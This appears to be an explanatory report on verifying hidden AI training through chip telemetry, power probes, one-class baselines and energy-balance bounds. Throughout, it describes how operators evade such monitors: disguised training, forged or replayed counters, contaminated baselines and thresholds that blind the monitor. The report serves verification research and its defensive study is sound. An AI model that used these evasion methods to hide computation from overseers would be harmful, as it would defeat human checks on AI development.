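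One reading a second is too slow to show the one-second training cycle that the tracker follows. The classifier has to rely on slower patterns and on the other eight counters. Rahman and Tajdari cut the readings into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and reduced each window to 166 numbers, or features. Most features are simple statistics, such as the average, the maximum and the spread of each counter. Others capture rhythm. The autocorrelation at a lag of k seconds, for instance, is

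r(k) = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²,

where xₜ is the reading at second t and x̄ is the average over the window. If a load rises and falls every ten seconds, r(10) is high and r(5) is negative.

A decision tree sorts windows using a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, such as whether power varies by more than 20%. The algorithm that builds the tree chooses each question so that the two resulting groups are each as close as possible to all training or all inference. It commonly measures how mixed a group is with 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group's windows that come from training. For 100 windows, half from training and half from inference, the measure starts at 0.5. If a question puts 45 training and 5 inference windows in one group, and the reverse in the other, the measure falls to 0.18 in both. The algorithm then looks for the next question within each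 group.

A single tree tends to memorise chance patterns in its examples. A random forest reduces this problem by growing many trees, each from a random selection of the windows, and by limiting each question to a random selection of the features (about a dozen of the 166 here). The trees then make different mistakes, and averaging their answers cancels many of them. Rahman and Tajdari's forest has 400 trees. Its score is the average, across all the trees, of the probability that a window shows training, and the verifier can raise or lower the threshold on this score without refitting the forest.

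Simpler rules did worse. One such rule flags any chip that, as in training, does a lot of arithmetic for every byte it fetches from memory. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100, and 101 of them fell within the training range. Prefill was almost indistinguishable from training by this measure. A method that uses only a weighted sum of the features classified 89.8% of windows correctly, compared with 98.2% for the forest, so much of the information must lie in combinations of features.

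For practical use, two forests split the decision. One classifies the work as AI or not. The other separates training from inference without using the absolute levels of power and memory, so it cannot memorise how much power a particular model draws on a particular chip.

### Testing on work the classifier has not met

A forest should score well on windows it has already seen, so researchers test it on data they held back, and the choice of that data greatly affects the score. Rahman and Tajdari's 30-second windows start every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their readings. Splitting the windows at random would have given nearly every test window a close copy in the fitting data. Instead, they kept all windows from the same run on one side of the split. Their headline accuracy of 98.2% comes from this test, in which the classifier has not seen the run but has usually seen other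 runs of the same workload.

| What the fitting data left out | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The run | 98.2% |
| The entire workload, undisguised | 97.6% on average |
| The type of chip | 100% on eight types, above 99% on the B200 |
| The family of disguises | 92.2% on average, 43% for the hardest |

In the first test, the forest flagged 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. If the verifier scored one window every 30 seconds and acted on every flag, a chip that never trained anything would set off about 88 false alarms a day.

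The second row is closest to the situation of a verifier whose operator runs unfamiliar software. Its average of 97.6% is encouraging, but it covers only about 90 undisguised workloads. The forest could have reached that average by being right every time on 88 of them and wrong every time on the other two. The collection also lacks inference for many simultaneous users, which is the work a chatbot company would declare.

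The classifier worked surprisingly well on a new type of chip when it was fitted on data from the other eight types. However, it had already seen the same workloads on those eight, and the test seems to have left out disguised runs. Fitting on a single type was riskier. Forests fitted on one data-centre chip scored above 90% on another, but those fitted on a consumer chip often scored below 50% on a data-centre chip. A verifier would therefore need examples from varied hardware.

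None of the runs used more than eight chips. Independent researchers cannot afford much bigger runs, and large AI companies have little reason to publish labelled recordings of theirs. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a 2026 forum post, proposes that publicly funded computing centres publish labelled recordings of large runs. It suggests starting with Alps in Switzerland, a cluster of more than 10,000 Nvidia chips on which researchers develop the open model Apertus.

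### The optimiser update in the supply current

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured a single signal about ten million times a second. They clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses the magnetic field around a wire, onto the power cable of one H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip newer than the H100. They recorded 930 five-second traces. Of these, 680 came from 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three ordinary forms of training. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip.

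This probe responds only to changes faster than 34 cycles a second, so it can't directly measure the steady current or the slow training cycle. But the strength of the fast ripple in the current rises and falls with the workload, so Gargiulo and Kulp recovered the training cycle by calculating that strength for every two milliseconds. They described each trace with 30 features, none of which depends on the absolute size of the signal, and again used two forests in sequence.

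They kept all traces of a model together when dividing the data, so the forests were tested only on models absent from their training data. Accuracy was 97% across three classes (training, inference and non-AI work), compared with 55% for always guessing "training". The very high reading rate was unnecessary, since accuracy was still 95% when they kept only one reading in 256, or about 38,000 a second.

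Training stood out mainly because of the optimiser update, when the chip changes the model's parameters at the end of each step. During the update, the chip reads and writes many numbers but does little arithmetic with each, so memory speed limits the work. The current briefly fluctuates less, and more of the remaining ripple is at low frequencies. Inference has no optimiser update because it doesn't change the parameters.

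Gargiulo and Kulp turned this into a second detector. For each trace it calculates the depth of the deepest dip,

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median),

where both quantities refer to the strength of the ripple. If the depth exceeds a threshold and most of the ripple during the dip lies below 10,000 cycles a second, the detector changes a verdict of "inference" to "training". The check on frequency matters because an idle chip also produces deep dips.

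Large runs may need longer recordings. Every training trace in this collection contained at least one complete update, but one step of Llama 3.1 405B takes 6.2 seconds, so a five-second window placed at random would miss a brief update in such a run about 19% of the time. The inference traces contain only prefill. This makes distinguishing them from training a hard test, but it leaves decode untested, and decode takes up much of a chatbot's working time.

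### Detection when the operator disguises training

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises for training runs, measured how well the existing classifier detected them, and then added the disguised runs to its examples. This produced 20 families of disguises. A classifier fitted only on honest work detected from 0 to 100% of the disguised training, depending on the family. Once the examples included a family, detection of that family rose to 100%.

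An operator is unlikely to use only disguises that the verifier already knows, so Rahman and Tajdari left out one family at a time, fitted the classifier on the rest and tested it on the missing one. Detection was at least 90% for 15 of the 20 families. For the four that spread training over several chips, it was at least 99.6%. The hardest cases came from the last round, in which the evader could study the previous round's classifier. Detection was 87% and 43% for the two families from that round.

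The average of 92.2% is a poor guide to what a verifier should expect, because it depends on how many easy disguises the researchers included. The 43% figure is more informative because an operator who can test its disguises in advance will use the one that works best, though a new disguise could work even better. Rahman and Tajdari expect evasion to be uneconomic for the largest models, but leave the cost of beating a known classifier to future work.

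Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces under four disguises, labelled A to D here. To measure how much the disguises slowed training, they compared its speed with that of ordinary training on four of the models. The detection ranges account for differences among the 17 models.

| Disguise | Loss of training speed | Detected: fitted on honest work only | Detected: fitted on the other three disguises | Detected: fitted on all four, tested on new models |
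|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| A | 28–56% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 39–42% | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 48–56% | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| D | 34–69% | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| D, with the dip detector | 34–69% | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

At these speeds, a run that normally takes 30 days would take between 42 and 98 days. The last two columns show that an unfamiliar disguise causes more trouble than an unfamiliar model.

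The dip detector nearly closes the gap for disguise D, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed it after seeing that disguise. They also set its threshold so that it added no false alarms on their own honest recordings. On recordings not used to set the threshold, it raised the false-alarm rate of the forest fitted on the other three disguises by about 2.5 percentage points. Nobody has yet tested it against an operator who knows about it.

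Fitting a classifier with disguised examples can also make it worse at recognising permitted work. Kimpson ran two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings made with a different sampling rate and a much smaller model. The one fitted with disguised examples flagged every window of declared prefill as training, while the one fitted without them missed one hidden run entirely. A verifier should therefore test a classifier on unfamiliar permitted work as well as on unfamiliar disguises.

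### On-chip counters or an external probe

Counters are by far the cheaper choice because they are already inside the chips. They also cover several aspects of the work at once and reveal little about what a model has learned or what its users ask. Their weakness, which better training examples for the classifier cannot fix, is that the readings pass through software on the operator's machine. That software could report invented values or replay old ones from permitted work.

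How much this matters depends on who might be cheating. A cloud company checking whether a customer is training a model can trust its own readings because it controls the machine, at least if the customer rents computing time without gaining control of the underlying system. Such a company could use counters for this today. Under an agreement between states, however, the suspected party owns the machine, so the other side can't trust the readings in the same way.

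Power counters can be inaccurate even when nobody has tampered with them. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, compared the power readings of more than 70 Nvidia chips with external measurements or known test loads. On the A100 and H100, the sensor covered only a quarter of the running time, so the same short program appeared to draw anything from 80 to 200 watts. Nvidia has since added an instantaneous reading, as *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes, but built-in sensors remain slow. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Nvidia's documentation gives no accuracy figure for the A100's total energy counter. A classifier can tolerate such errors if they are the same in its training examples and in use, but they do more harm when a verifier needs to add up energy.

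An external probe belongs to the verifier, so an operator who wants to change its readings has to change the work or tamper with the probe. But the verifier needs access to the inside of the servers and probably staff on site to guard the equipment. The H200 in the experiment was a plug-in card with its own power cable, to which a probe could be clamped. Many data-centre chips have no such cable because they draw power through a shared board.

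A fast probe may also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the structure and parameters of neural networks, and even users' text, from physical signals, so operators would have good reason to object to ten million readings a second. A slower probe should reveal less and would produce far less data. At two bytes a reading, ten million readings a second would produce about 1.7 terabytes a day for every chip, while 38,000 would produce less than 7 gigabytes.

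Power measurements at the wall socket and the chip's own counters can check each other. Rahman and Tajdari recorded a desktop computer's power at the wall during 49 workloads. For ordinary AI and scientific work, the wall reading was 68 to 80 watts higher than the chip's reading. With some disguises, the gap grew to 180 to 230 watts, which the chip's counters could not show. In a follow-up project, described in Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, Rahman plans to add a current coil, a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors, because someone evading detection could falsify the counters.

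### What trustworthy counters would require

Rahman and Tajdari set three conditions for using counters against the owner of the hardware. The monitoring program must read its values from a part of the chip that the owner cannot alter. The chip must sign the readings with a key built into the hardware and include a fresh random number from the verifier, so that nobody can substitute or replay them. The verifier also needs proof that the machine is running the agreed monitoring program, since an altered one could label everything as inference.

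Current chips do not meet these conditions. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress an H100's counters. Manufacturers offer protected areas where software can run shielded from the rest of the machine, but researchers have broken into several of them, some cheaply.

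Ansari compares three ways to build a better mechanism. Adapting the existing counters would cost least, but a determined opponent could defeat them most easily because engineers designed them to find faults. A chip could instead contain thousands of small security circuits, each able to block the chip's work. By Ansari's figures, 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, but they would lie exposed across its surface. The third option is a separate guard processor, in a sealed enclosure, that watches everything entering or leaving the AI chip. It would be easier to protect, but it might slow the chip down, and nobody has published how much. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, plus another four years until enough chips contain them.

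Monfared and colleagues looked for a method that doesn't require trusting the chip or its host computer. Their verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer comes late. They tried puzzles that load different parts of the chip, including one made of the matrix multiplications that AI models depend on. Larger language models running on the same chip delayed the answers more. But the puzzles have to run continuously, which uses power and slows down legitimate work.

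Another of their tests needs only occasional queries. The verifier fills much of the chip's memory with random data, 60 gigabytes on an H100. At unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart, it requests a calculation that requires reading the data in random order. If the operator has moved the data out to make room for a model, the chip must fetch them over a slower link, and the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. This delay revealed a 72-billion-parameter model that was too large to share the memory with the test data.

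The memory test barely slowed the models running beside it, but it takes up memory an honest operator would want to use, so it would suit chips the operator has declared idle or reserved for small jobs. Monfared and colleagues have not set thresholds or measured false-alarm and detection rates for any of these tests. A late answer shows only that the chip is busy or its memory is full, which inference can cause as easily as training.

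## Baselines recorded from declared work

Classifiers have the most trouble with disguises that are missing from their training examples. A one-class model needs no examples of disguises, because it learns only from declared work. In November 2026, Kimpson published a test of this design on signals measured outside the chip, having found no earlier one. The design worked very well, but only when nothing was wrong with the baseline recordings.

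An alarm from a one-class model is less specific than one from a classifier, because any work unlike the declared work can trigger it, including hidden training, a physics simulation or a new version of the declared model. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, which is correct for this design. It also flagged every window of a run that did the arithmetic of training but discarded the updates, so an alarm does not prove that a model learned anything. The design therefore suits agreements that require the operator to declare every job. Without that rule, no recording can cover all permitted work, because that work has no clear boundary.

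### What Kimpson recorded

Kimpson clamped a Rogowski probe to the power cable of one H200, as Gargiulo and Kulp had done, and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. The chip ran a language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work consisted of decode, prefill and idling. Other recordings contained ordinary training, training disguised in five ways, and non-AI work. Some recordings ran long enough for training to start and stop in the middle of declared inference, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp's five-second traces each held a single workload.

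Kimpson represents each five-second window with 25 features, adapted from those Gargiulo and Kulp chose to separate training from inference. The choice of features therefore brought some knowledge of training into the baseline, even though the model was fitted without any windows from training workloads.

### How an isolation forest scores a window

The one-class model is an isolation forest, the algorithm that Shoman and colleagues applied to a simulated reprocessing plant. The algorithm builds each tree from a random sample of the reference windows. It splits the sample at a random point in the range of a randomly chosen feature, then splits each part again with a new random feature and point, until the windows are separate or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

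Suppose five windows have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 on some feature. The first cut is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 10, so it has a two-thirds chance of landing between 4 and 10 and isolating the 10. *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) gives a formula for the average number of cuts needed to isolate a value when there is only one feature. In this example, the average is about 1.4 for the 10 and 3.4 for the 3.

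The forest averages the number of cuts over all its trees and converts the average, h, into a score:

s = 2^(−h/c), with c = 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n.

Here n is the number of windows in each tree's sample, and c is a typical number of cuts for a sample of that size. A window that takes c cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes fewer cuts scores closer to 1. With 256 windows per tree, the default in the software Kimpson used, c is about 10.2.

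Kimpson built 500 trees from 680 windows of declared work. The forest sends each new window down the existing trees and counts the cuts along its path. The most ordinary declared window scored 0.39, or about 14 cuts. Training windows scored between 0.66 and 0.71, or about five to six cuts.

Non-AI work scored in the same narrow range as training, so a higher score is not stronger evidence of training. One likely reason for the overlap is that the cuts fall only within the range of the reference windows, so a window far outside that range follows the same path as one just outside it.

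### From scores to alarms

A model tends to score the data it was fitted to too favorably, so the threshold should come from separate recordings. Kimpson used 340 windows from another day, half decode and half idle, and set the threshold so that 5% of them (17 windows) scored above it. This threshold was 0.629, equivalent to about seven cuts.

The monitor scores a new five-second window every second. An alarm starts when at least three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and it ends after five unflagged windows in a row. If each declared window had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, three or more out of five would be flagged about 0.1% of the time. But neighbouring windows share four of their five seconds, so the rule filters out fewer false alarms than it would if the windows were independent.

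With complete reference recordings, the forest flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in every group of disguised training. Kimpson then ran the monitor over a full test day, which contained 192 episodes of training within declared inference. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The recording cut four of them short, and the monitor caught all of the other 188.

The median delay between the start of training and the alarm was three seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on. Kimpson counted those episodes as caught because the monitor flagged few of the windows between episodes.

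The monitor raised no alarms in 28 minutes of declared decode and one alarm in more than eight hours of idling. But 28 minutes without an alarm is too short a period to rule out a true rate of about six alarms an hour during decode.

Kimpson varied the share of threshold windows allowed above the threshold from 1% to 10%, and separately varied the alarm rule from two of three windows to five of five. The monitor caught all 188 episodes at every setting tested.

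The margin between declared and hidden work was small, however. The lowest score in the disguised run that most resembled declared work was 0.658. Resampling the threshold recordings gave thresholds from 0.545 to 0.641, so in the worst case that score was only 0.017 above the threshold. A few declared windows, all at the very start of a decode run, scored above 0.658.

### When a workload is missing from the reference

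The reference recordings have two parts, one for fitting the forest and one for setting the threshold. Kimpson left declared workloads out of one or both parts, as an inspector might by mistake. The table shows how this changed the results for the disguise that came closest to declared work and for the test day.

| Forest learned from | Threshold set from | Threshold | Disguised windows flagged | Training episodes on the test day | Time in alarm while idle |
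|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 0.629 | 100% | All 188 caught | Almost none |
| Decode | Decode | 0.569 | 100% | 164 began during an existing alarm | 99.97% |
| Decode | Decode, idle | 0.786 | 0% | All 188 missed | None |

In the second row, the forest's training data included no idle chips, so it flags idling as undeclared work. This makes the monitor useless, but the verifier will notice, because the alarm is on almost constantly while the chip idles, which is permitted. The number of alarms would be a poor sign of this problem. The monitor raised only four separate alarms in more than eight hours of idling, because the alarms hardly ever ended.

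The failure in the third row is more dangerous because, during declared work, the monitor behaves as a good one would. The forest again gives idle windows high anomaly scores, but now they make up half of the windows that set the threshold. Only 5% of those windows may exceed the threshold, so it ends up among the idle scores and above nearly every training score. The monitor then raises no alarms during declared work and misses all hidden training.

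Raising the threshold can also hide other gaps. The forest in the last two rows was also trained without prefill. It flagged every prefill window at a threshold of 0.569, which would have revealed the omission, but flagged none at 0.786.

### Requirements on the verifier

The monitor can also fail if the reference recordings contain training. When Kimpson added windows of ordinary training to either part of the reference, the monitor began to miss hidden training but raised no additional alarms on declared work. In some cases, a small share of training windows was enough to cause this. The verifier therefore has to witness both recordings and be sure of what the chip is running throughout. The temporary code access that Scher and Thiergart propose would help with this.

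The verifier should also hold back some recordings of each declared workload and check that the monitor accepts them. Comparing thresholds would also help. In Kimpson's data, adding idle recordings to those used to set the threshold raised it from 0.569 to 0.786, a large enough increase to give a verifier reason to question the fit.

A monitor that raises no flags may be broken, so the verifier needs to test it with known training. In such a test, the working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, while the blinded monitor in the last row of the table flagged 0.17%. A single test run would therefore have revealed the fault.

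Ordinary training is too easy to detect to show whether a reference is contaminated. In one of Kimpson's experiments, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training after it had stopped detecting the hardest disguised run altogether. The test examples have to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training the verifier is worried about. So a verifier can fit a one-class model without disguised examples, but still needs them to check the detector.

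### How signatures change from day to day

When Scher and Thiergart proposed recording declared work, they did not know how stable its signature would be. In Kimpson's data, which cover five days, decode's signature was steady. The complete baseline flagged only five of 850 windows from four different days, and all five were at the start of a run. Three of the five runs were used to build the baseline, which makes this result look somewhat better than it should, but the false-alarm rate on the other two runs was also 0.6%.

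Idling varied more, with the baseline flagging 9% of the idle windows recorded for the threshold but only 0.1% of those recorded a day earlier. This may be partly because Kimpson's recorder had no filter against false frequencies. An idle chip draws so little current that fast noise from outside the measured range could be up to 13 times as large as the real signal. A verifier would benefit from including such a filter.

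The variation in idling also explains why so few decode windows were flagged. Idle windows with high scores raised the threshold well above the decode scores.

A short recording from a single day was a poor baseline. For each of three days, Kimpson built a baseline from ten windows spread over about four minutes of a decode run. On average, these baselines flagged 29% of decode windows from the other days and 11% from the rest of their own run. They were much smaller than the complete baseline and used a different flagging rule, so 11% is a more informative comparison than 0.6%. The higher rate on other days suggests that the chip's current changes from day to day even when the work does not, and that inspectors should spread their recordings over several sessions.

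Baker and colleagues suggest recording the reference on the verifier's own chips, which would keep the operator from secretly including training in it. But if one chip's signature shifts noticeably within days, the signatures of two chips may differ by more, and Kimpson did not test whether they do.

### One-class models and classifiers on the same data

Kimpson also fitted classifiers that followed Gargiulo and Kulp's design and set their thresholds using the same 5% rule. The table compares them on the disguised run that most resembled declared work and on held-out decode.

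| Detector | Examples of training used | Hidden windows detected | Decode windows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class model | None | 100% | 0.6% |
| Classifier | Ordinary and disguised | 100% | 1.5% |
| Classifier | Ordinary only | 100% | 5.3% |
| Classifier from separate recordings | Ordinary only | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The first of the three classifiers was trained on disguises other than the one on which Kimpson tested it. It also caught all 188 episodes on the test day. Its weakest result was on another disguise, where it detected 76% of the windows in one run. It raised three alarms during the 28 minutes of decode, while the one-class model raised none, but this difference is too small to establish which has the lower false-alarm rate. Its one clear advantage was that it raised no alarms on non-AI work.

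Its threshold was fragile, however. Almost 99% of the windows used to set it had a score of exactly zero, so the threshold was also zero. A vote for training from just one of the 500 trees was then enough to flag a window of AI work, and a small change in the declared work could have set off many false alarms.

The first two classifiers also had an advantage that a verifier might not have, because their examples came from the monitored chip and included its declared work. The last classifier learned from recordings of different jobs, made on the same chip with the same probe. It missed nearly all of the hidden run and flagged every window of declared prefill as training.

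Kimpson found similar problems in Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers. A simple check would have missed these problems, because both classifiers flagged every window of ordinary training and no decode. One of them also flagged all declared prefill, but its overall error rate on declared inference was still acceptable, at about 17%, because the recordings contained far more decode than prefill. A verifier should therefore look at the error rate for each workload separately.

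In these comparisons, a classifier and a one-class model each worked when their fitting data covered the declared work and gave wrong results otherwise, so the comparisons do not show that one-class models are better in general. The one-class model does have a practical advantage, because the verifier can tell from the operator's declaration which recordings to collect.

### Baselines learned during operation

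Cloud companies use unsupervised monitoring, which needs no labelled examples, to find faults in their own clusters. *Seeing is believing* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for problems that slow AI work without stopping it, such as badly placed processes or chips with too little power. The cloud company cannot see inside its customers' virtual machines, so the system relies on about 400 hardware readings, taken ten times a second.

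The system builds its baseline from the job's first five three-second windows, so it needs none recorded in advance. It then compares each new window with all the earlier ones. Three detectors score every window: an isolation forest, a test of how far each reading lies from its average, and a test for unusual combinations of readings. The system flags a window only if at least two detectors agree.

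Chen and colleagues tested the two-of-three rule on healthy jobs by checking whether flagged windows resembled known faults. None did, compared with 2.3% of the windows flagged by the isolation forest alone. A verifier could combine several detectors in the same way, though the rule might also discard some true detections.

The researchers fitted an existing tool to one healthy run of a job and then repeated the job under the same conditions. More than half of the tool's error values in the healthy repeats were above its alarm threshold, which gave the researchers a reason to avoid recorded baselines. The result agrees with Kimpson's finding that one short session is not enough.

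A baseline learned during operation would be unsafe against an operator who wants to hide something. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system may miss a fault that is constant from the start. Hidden training that began before the monitoring could go unnoticed for the same reason. The system also adds each new phase of a job to its baseline, so training that started later might gradually be treated as normal. A cloud company looking for accidental faults can accept this risk, but a treaty verifier would have to fix the baseline at a time when it knew what the chips were doing.

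### Templates for nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers have a similar problem with reference measurements. US–Russian treaties have limited nuclear warheads indirectly, by counting the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. Yan and Glaser (2015), in *Nuclear Warhead Verification*, explain that future treaties may limit the warheads themselves. Inspectors would then have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works.

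Inspectors can verify a warhead by checking for general attributes, such as more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, or by comparing its radiation with a template recorded from a warhead known to be genuine. In one blind experiment, an instrument developed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components. A recording of declared work resembles a template. A classifier is more like an attribute test, since both look for features that a whole category shares.

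Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes. Templates work best when inspectors check many objects of the same type, while attributes work best when the objects differ but share certain features. By analogy, recordings of declared work should be more suitable for a site where thousands of chips serve the same model than for a research cluster whose jobs change every day.

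The most basic problem with a template is confirming that the reference warhead is genuine. Inspectors could choose one at random from the weapons a state has deployed. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, a 2017 paper, suggests an unannounced visit to a randomly chosen launch site. A state that depends on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to have fitted them with fake warheads.

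Random selection offers less protection in a data centre than it does with warheads, because a deployed warhead is very probably genuine, while a randomly chosen chip could be running hidden training. An unannounced recording would make it harder for the operator to prepare, but inspectors would still need to confirm what the chip was doing. They would also have to repeat the procedure whenever the declared work changed, whereas the template for a warhead type can stay in use as long as the design does.

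Both kinds of reference may contain secrets. Warhead researchers therefore place an information barrier between the instrument and the inspector, so that the inspector learns only whether the object matches the reference. The inspector must then trust the barrier, including its electronics. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes work on physical encryption that would remove the need to authenticate digital hardware. A power monitor could similarly report only whether the work matches its declaration, but both sides would have to be confident that nobody had altered the monitor.

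### From one chip to a data centre

Kimpson tested one model with 168 million parameters on one chip. Large training runs involve models thousands of times bigger, spread across many synchronised chips. Nobody has tested whether one probe could monitor several chips at once. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise checks might require a sensor for every data-centre chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

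The declared work was also unusually simple. A commercial service runs several models under changing loads and updates them often. Scher and Thiergart expect most chips to serve a fairly small number of popular models, which would keep the number of recordings manageable. But a baseline that covers more kinds of work also accepts a wider range of signals, which could leave more room for hidden training. Kimpson did not measure this effect, which matters because the gap between declared and hidden scores is narrow.

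Real operators may also hide training more skilfully. Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to the one-class model, and the recordings lack the disguise that earlier classifiers handled worst. All 188 episodes used the same kind of disguise, and the hardest one did not appear on the test day. The results for the other disguises come from recordings that Kimpson had during development but did not use to fit the forest. Only the false-alarm rates and the results for the continuous monitor come from data held back until the end. Those data included no declared prefill, so its false-alarm rate on new recordings is unknown.

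## How much hidden computation an energy balance can exclude

A classifier or a one-class model can alert a verifier to undeclared work, but neither measures how much there was. The amount matters when an agreement permits some training, because legal thresholds count arithmetic operations. The verifier therefore needs to know how many operations beyond those declared the chips could have performed with the metered energy.

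Baker and colleagues call this kind of bookkeeping compute accounting. The operator has to show that too little computing remains unexplained for a violation. Counting the hours that chips were switched on is easy, but a running chip may use anything from under 1% to about 90% of its arithmetic capacity, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. One of their proposals was therefore to convert metered energy into operations, and they warned that the conversion would be difficult. Kimpson, Baker and Graham, who also designed the cadence tracker, calculated how much uncertainty it leaves in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

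### From joules to operations

Part of a chip's power draw depends on how much arithmetic it does, and the rest does not:

P(t) = r(t) · F(t) + P₀(t).

F is the number of operations per second, where an operation is one multiplication or addition. r is the energy each operation costs, and P₀ is the overhead, such as leakage and cooling. Adding this up over the whole period of observation gives the energy balance:

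E = r_dec · C_dec + r_hid · C_hid + E₀.

C_dec and C_hid are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_dec and r_hid are the average energy used per operation of each kind, and E₀ is the total energy overhead. The verifier reads the total energy E from the meter and takes C_dec from the declaration. It could calculate C_hid if it also knew r_dec, r_hid and E₀, but the meter doesn't measure these separately.

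Suppose a chip draws 300 watts, of which 80 are overhead. The other 220 watts can power 220 trillion operations a second if each operation uses one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), or 110 trillion if each uses two. The meter reading is the same in both cases.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work ran. Random meter errors matter little over a long observation because they average out, but a separate check is needed to confirm that the declared work ran.

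### Why the energy per operation varies

A chip spends most of its arithmetic energy charging and discharging tiny circuits. The cost of an operation is

r = α · (C/N) · V²,

where V is the supply voltage, C the electrical capacitance of the circuits, α the share of it that switches in each tick of the chip's clock, and N the number of operations completed per tick. The clock speed itself cancels out, since a clock that ticks twice as fast doubles both the operations and the power they need. But a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, which makes each operation more expensive.

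To see how far r can vary, Kimpson, Baker and Graham multiplied matrices on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. Energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation, a factor of about 25.

| What varies | Why it changes the cost | Highest cost divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 32-bit numbers need more circuitry than 8-bit ones | 13.5 |
| Values of the data | Bits that stay the same need little energy | 1.88 |
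| Location of the data | Fetching from more distant memory switches more circuits | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | Energy rises with the square of the voltage | about 1.5 (estimated) |

The data affect a chip's power draw even though the chip carries out the same instructions whatever the numbers are. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found power differences of up to 67% on an A100 between runs of the same calculation with different numbers. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) adds that the higher-power run was only about 4% slower, so timing the job would barely show the difference. It also cites later tests on several Nvidia chips in which power changed by nearly 40%.

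The effect of location is small only for jobs that do a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data. When memory speed limits the work, as in decode, *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) predicts no linear relation between useful arithmetic and power.

The voltage figure is an estimate because the computing centre did not let the researchers set the clock speed, which stayed within about 3% throughout. Measurements on other hardware suggest that clock speed affects energy per operation. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of a small AI processor for use outside data centres, found that energy per operation was lowest at 0.7 gigahertz, well below the default of 1.3 gigahertz.

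### Two caps on hidden work

Hidden work can only add energy, so the verifier raises an alarm when the total is higher than honest work could explain. Let r_hi and r_lo be the highest and lowest plausible costs of a declared operation, and let the overhead lie somewhere in a range of width ΔE₀. The verifier has to accept any total up to

r_hi · C_dec + the highest plausible overhead.

In the worst case for the verifier, the declared work and the overhead actually cost the least they could, and each hidden operation costs only r_min, the lowest price the hardware allows. Putting these values into the energy balance gives the first cap, which comes from spare energy:

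C_hid ≤ [(r_hi − r_lo) · C_dec + ΔE₀] / r_min.

The second cap comes from spare machine time, because hidden work has to fit into whatever time the declared work leaves free.

Both caps are easier to compare as fractions of C_max, the number of operations the chip could perform during the observation at its rated speed in the declared number format. If declared work takes up a share h of this capacity, then

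β(h) = the smaller of s·h + b and γ·(1 − h).

Here β is the largest amount of hidden work that the verifier cannot exclude, divided by C_max. The other symbols are:

- s = (r_hi − r_lo)/r_min, the uncertainty about declared work;
- b = ΔE₀/(r_min · C_max), the uncertainty about overhead;
- γ, the chip's rated speed in the hidden work's format divided by its speed in the declared format.

More declared work leaves more energy unexplained but less time free. The operator chooses h, so the verifier can only promise the highest value of β, which lies where the two caps are equal. Solving s·h + b = γ·(1 − h) gives h = (γ − b)/(s + γ), and therefore

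β = γ(s + b)/(s + γ).

### The result for an A100

The main calculation assumes that the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and that the verifier has confirmed this. This removes the largest source of variation in the energy used per declared operation, which then ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

To estimate the overhead, the researchers measured the idle chip's power draw in five states, from cold to just after a heavy job. It drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts. With a 5% allowance for meter error at each end, the range is 41.2 watts wide.

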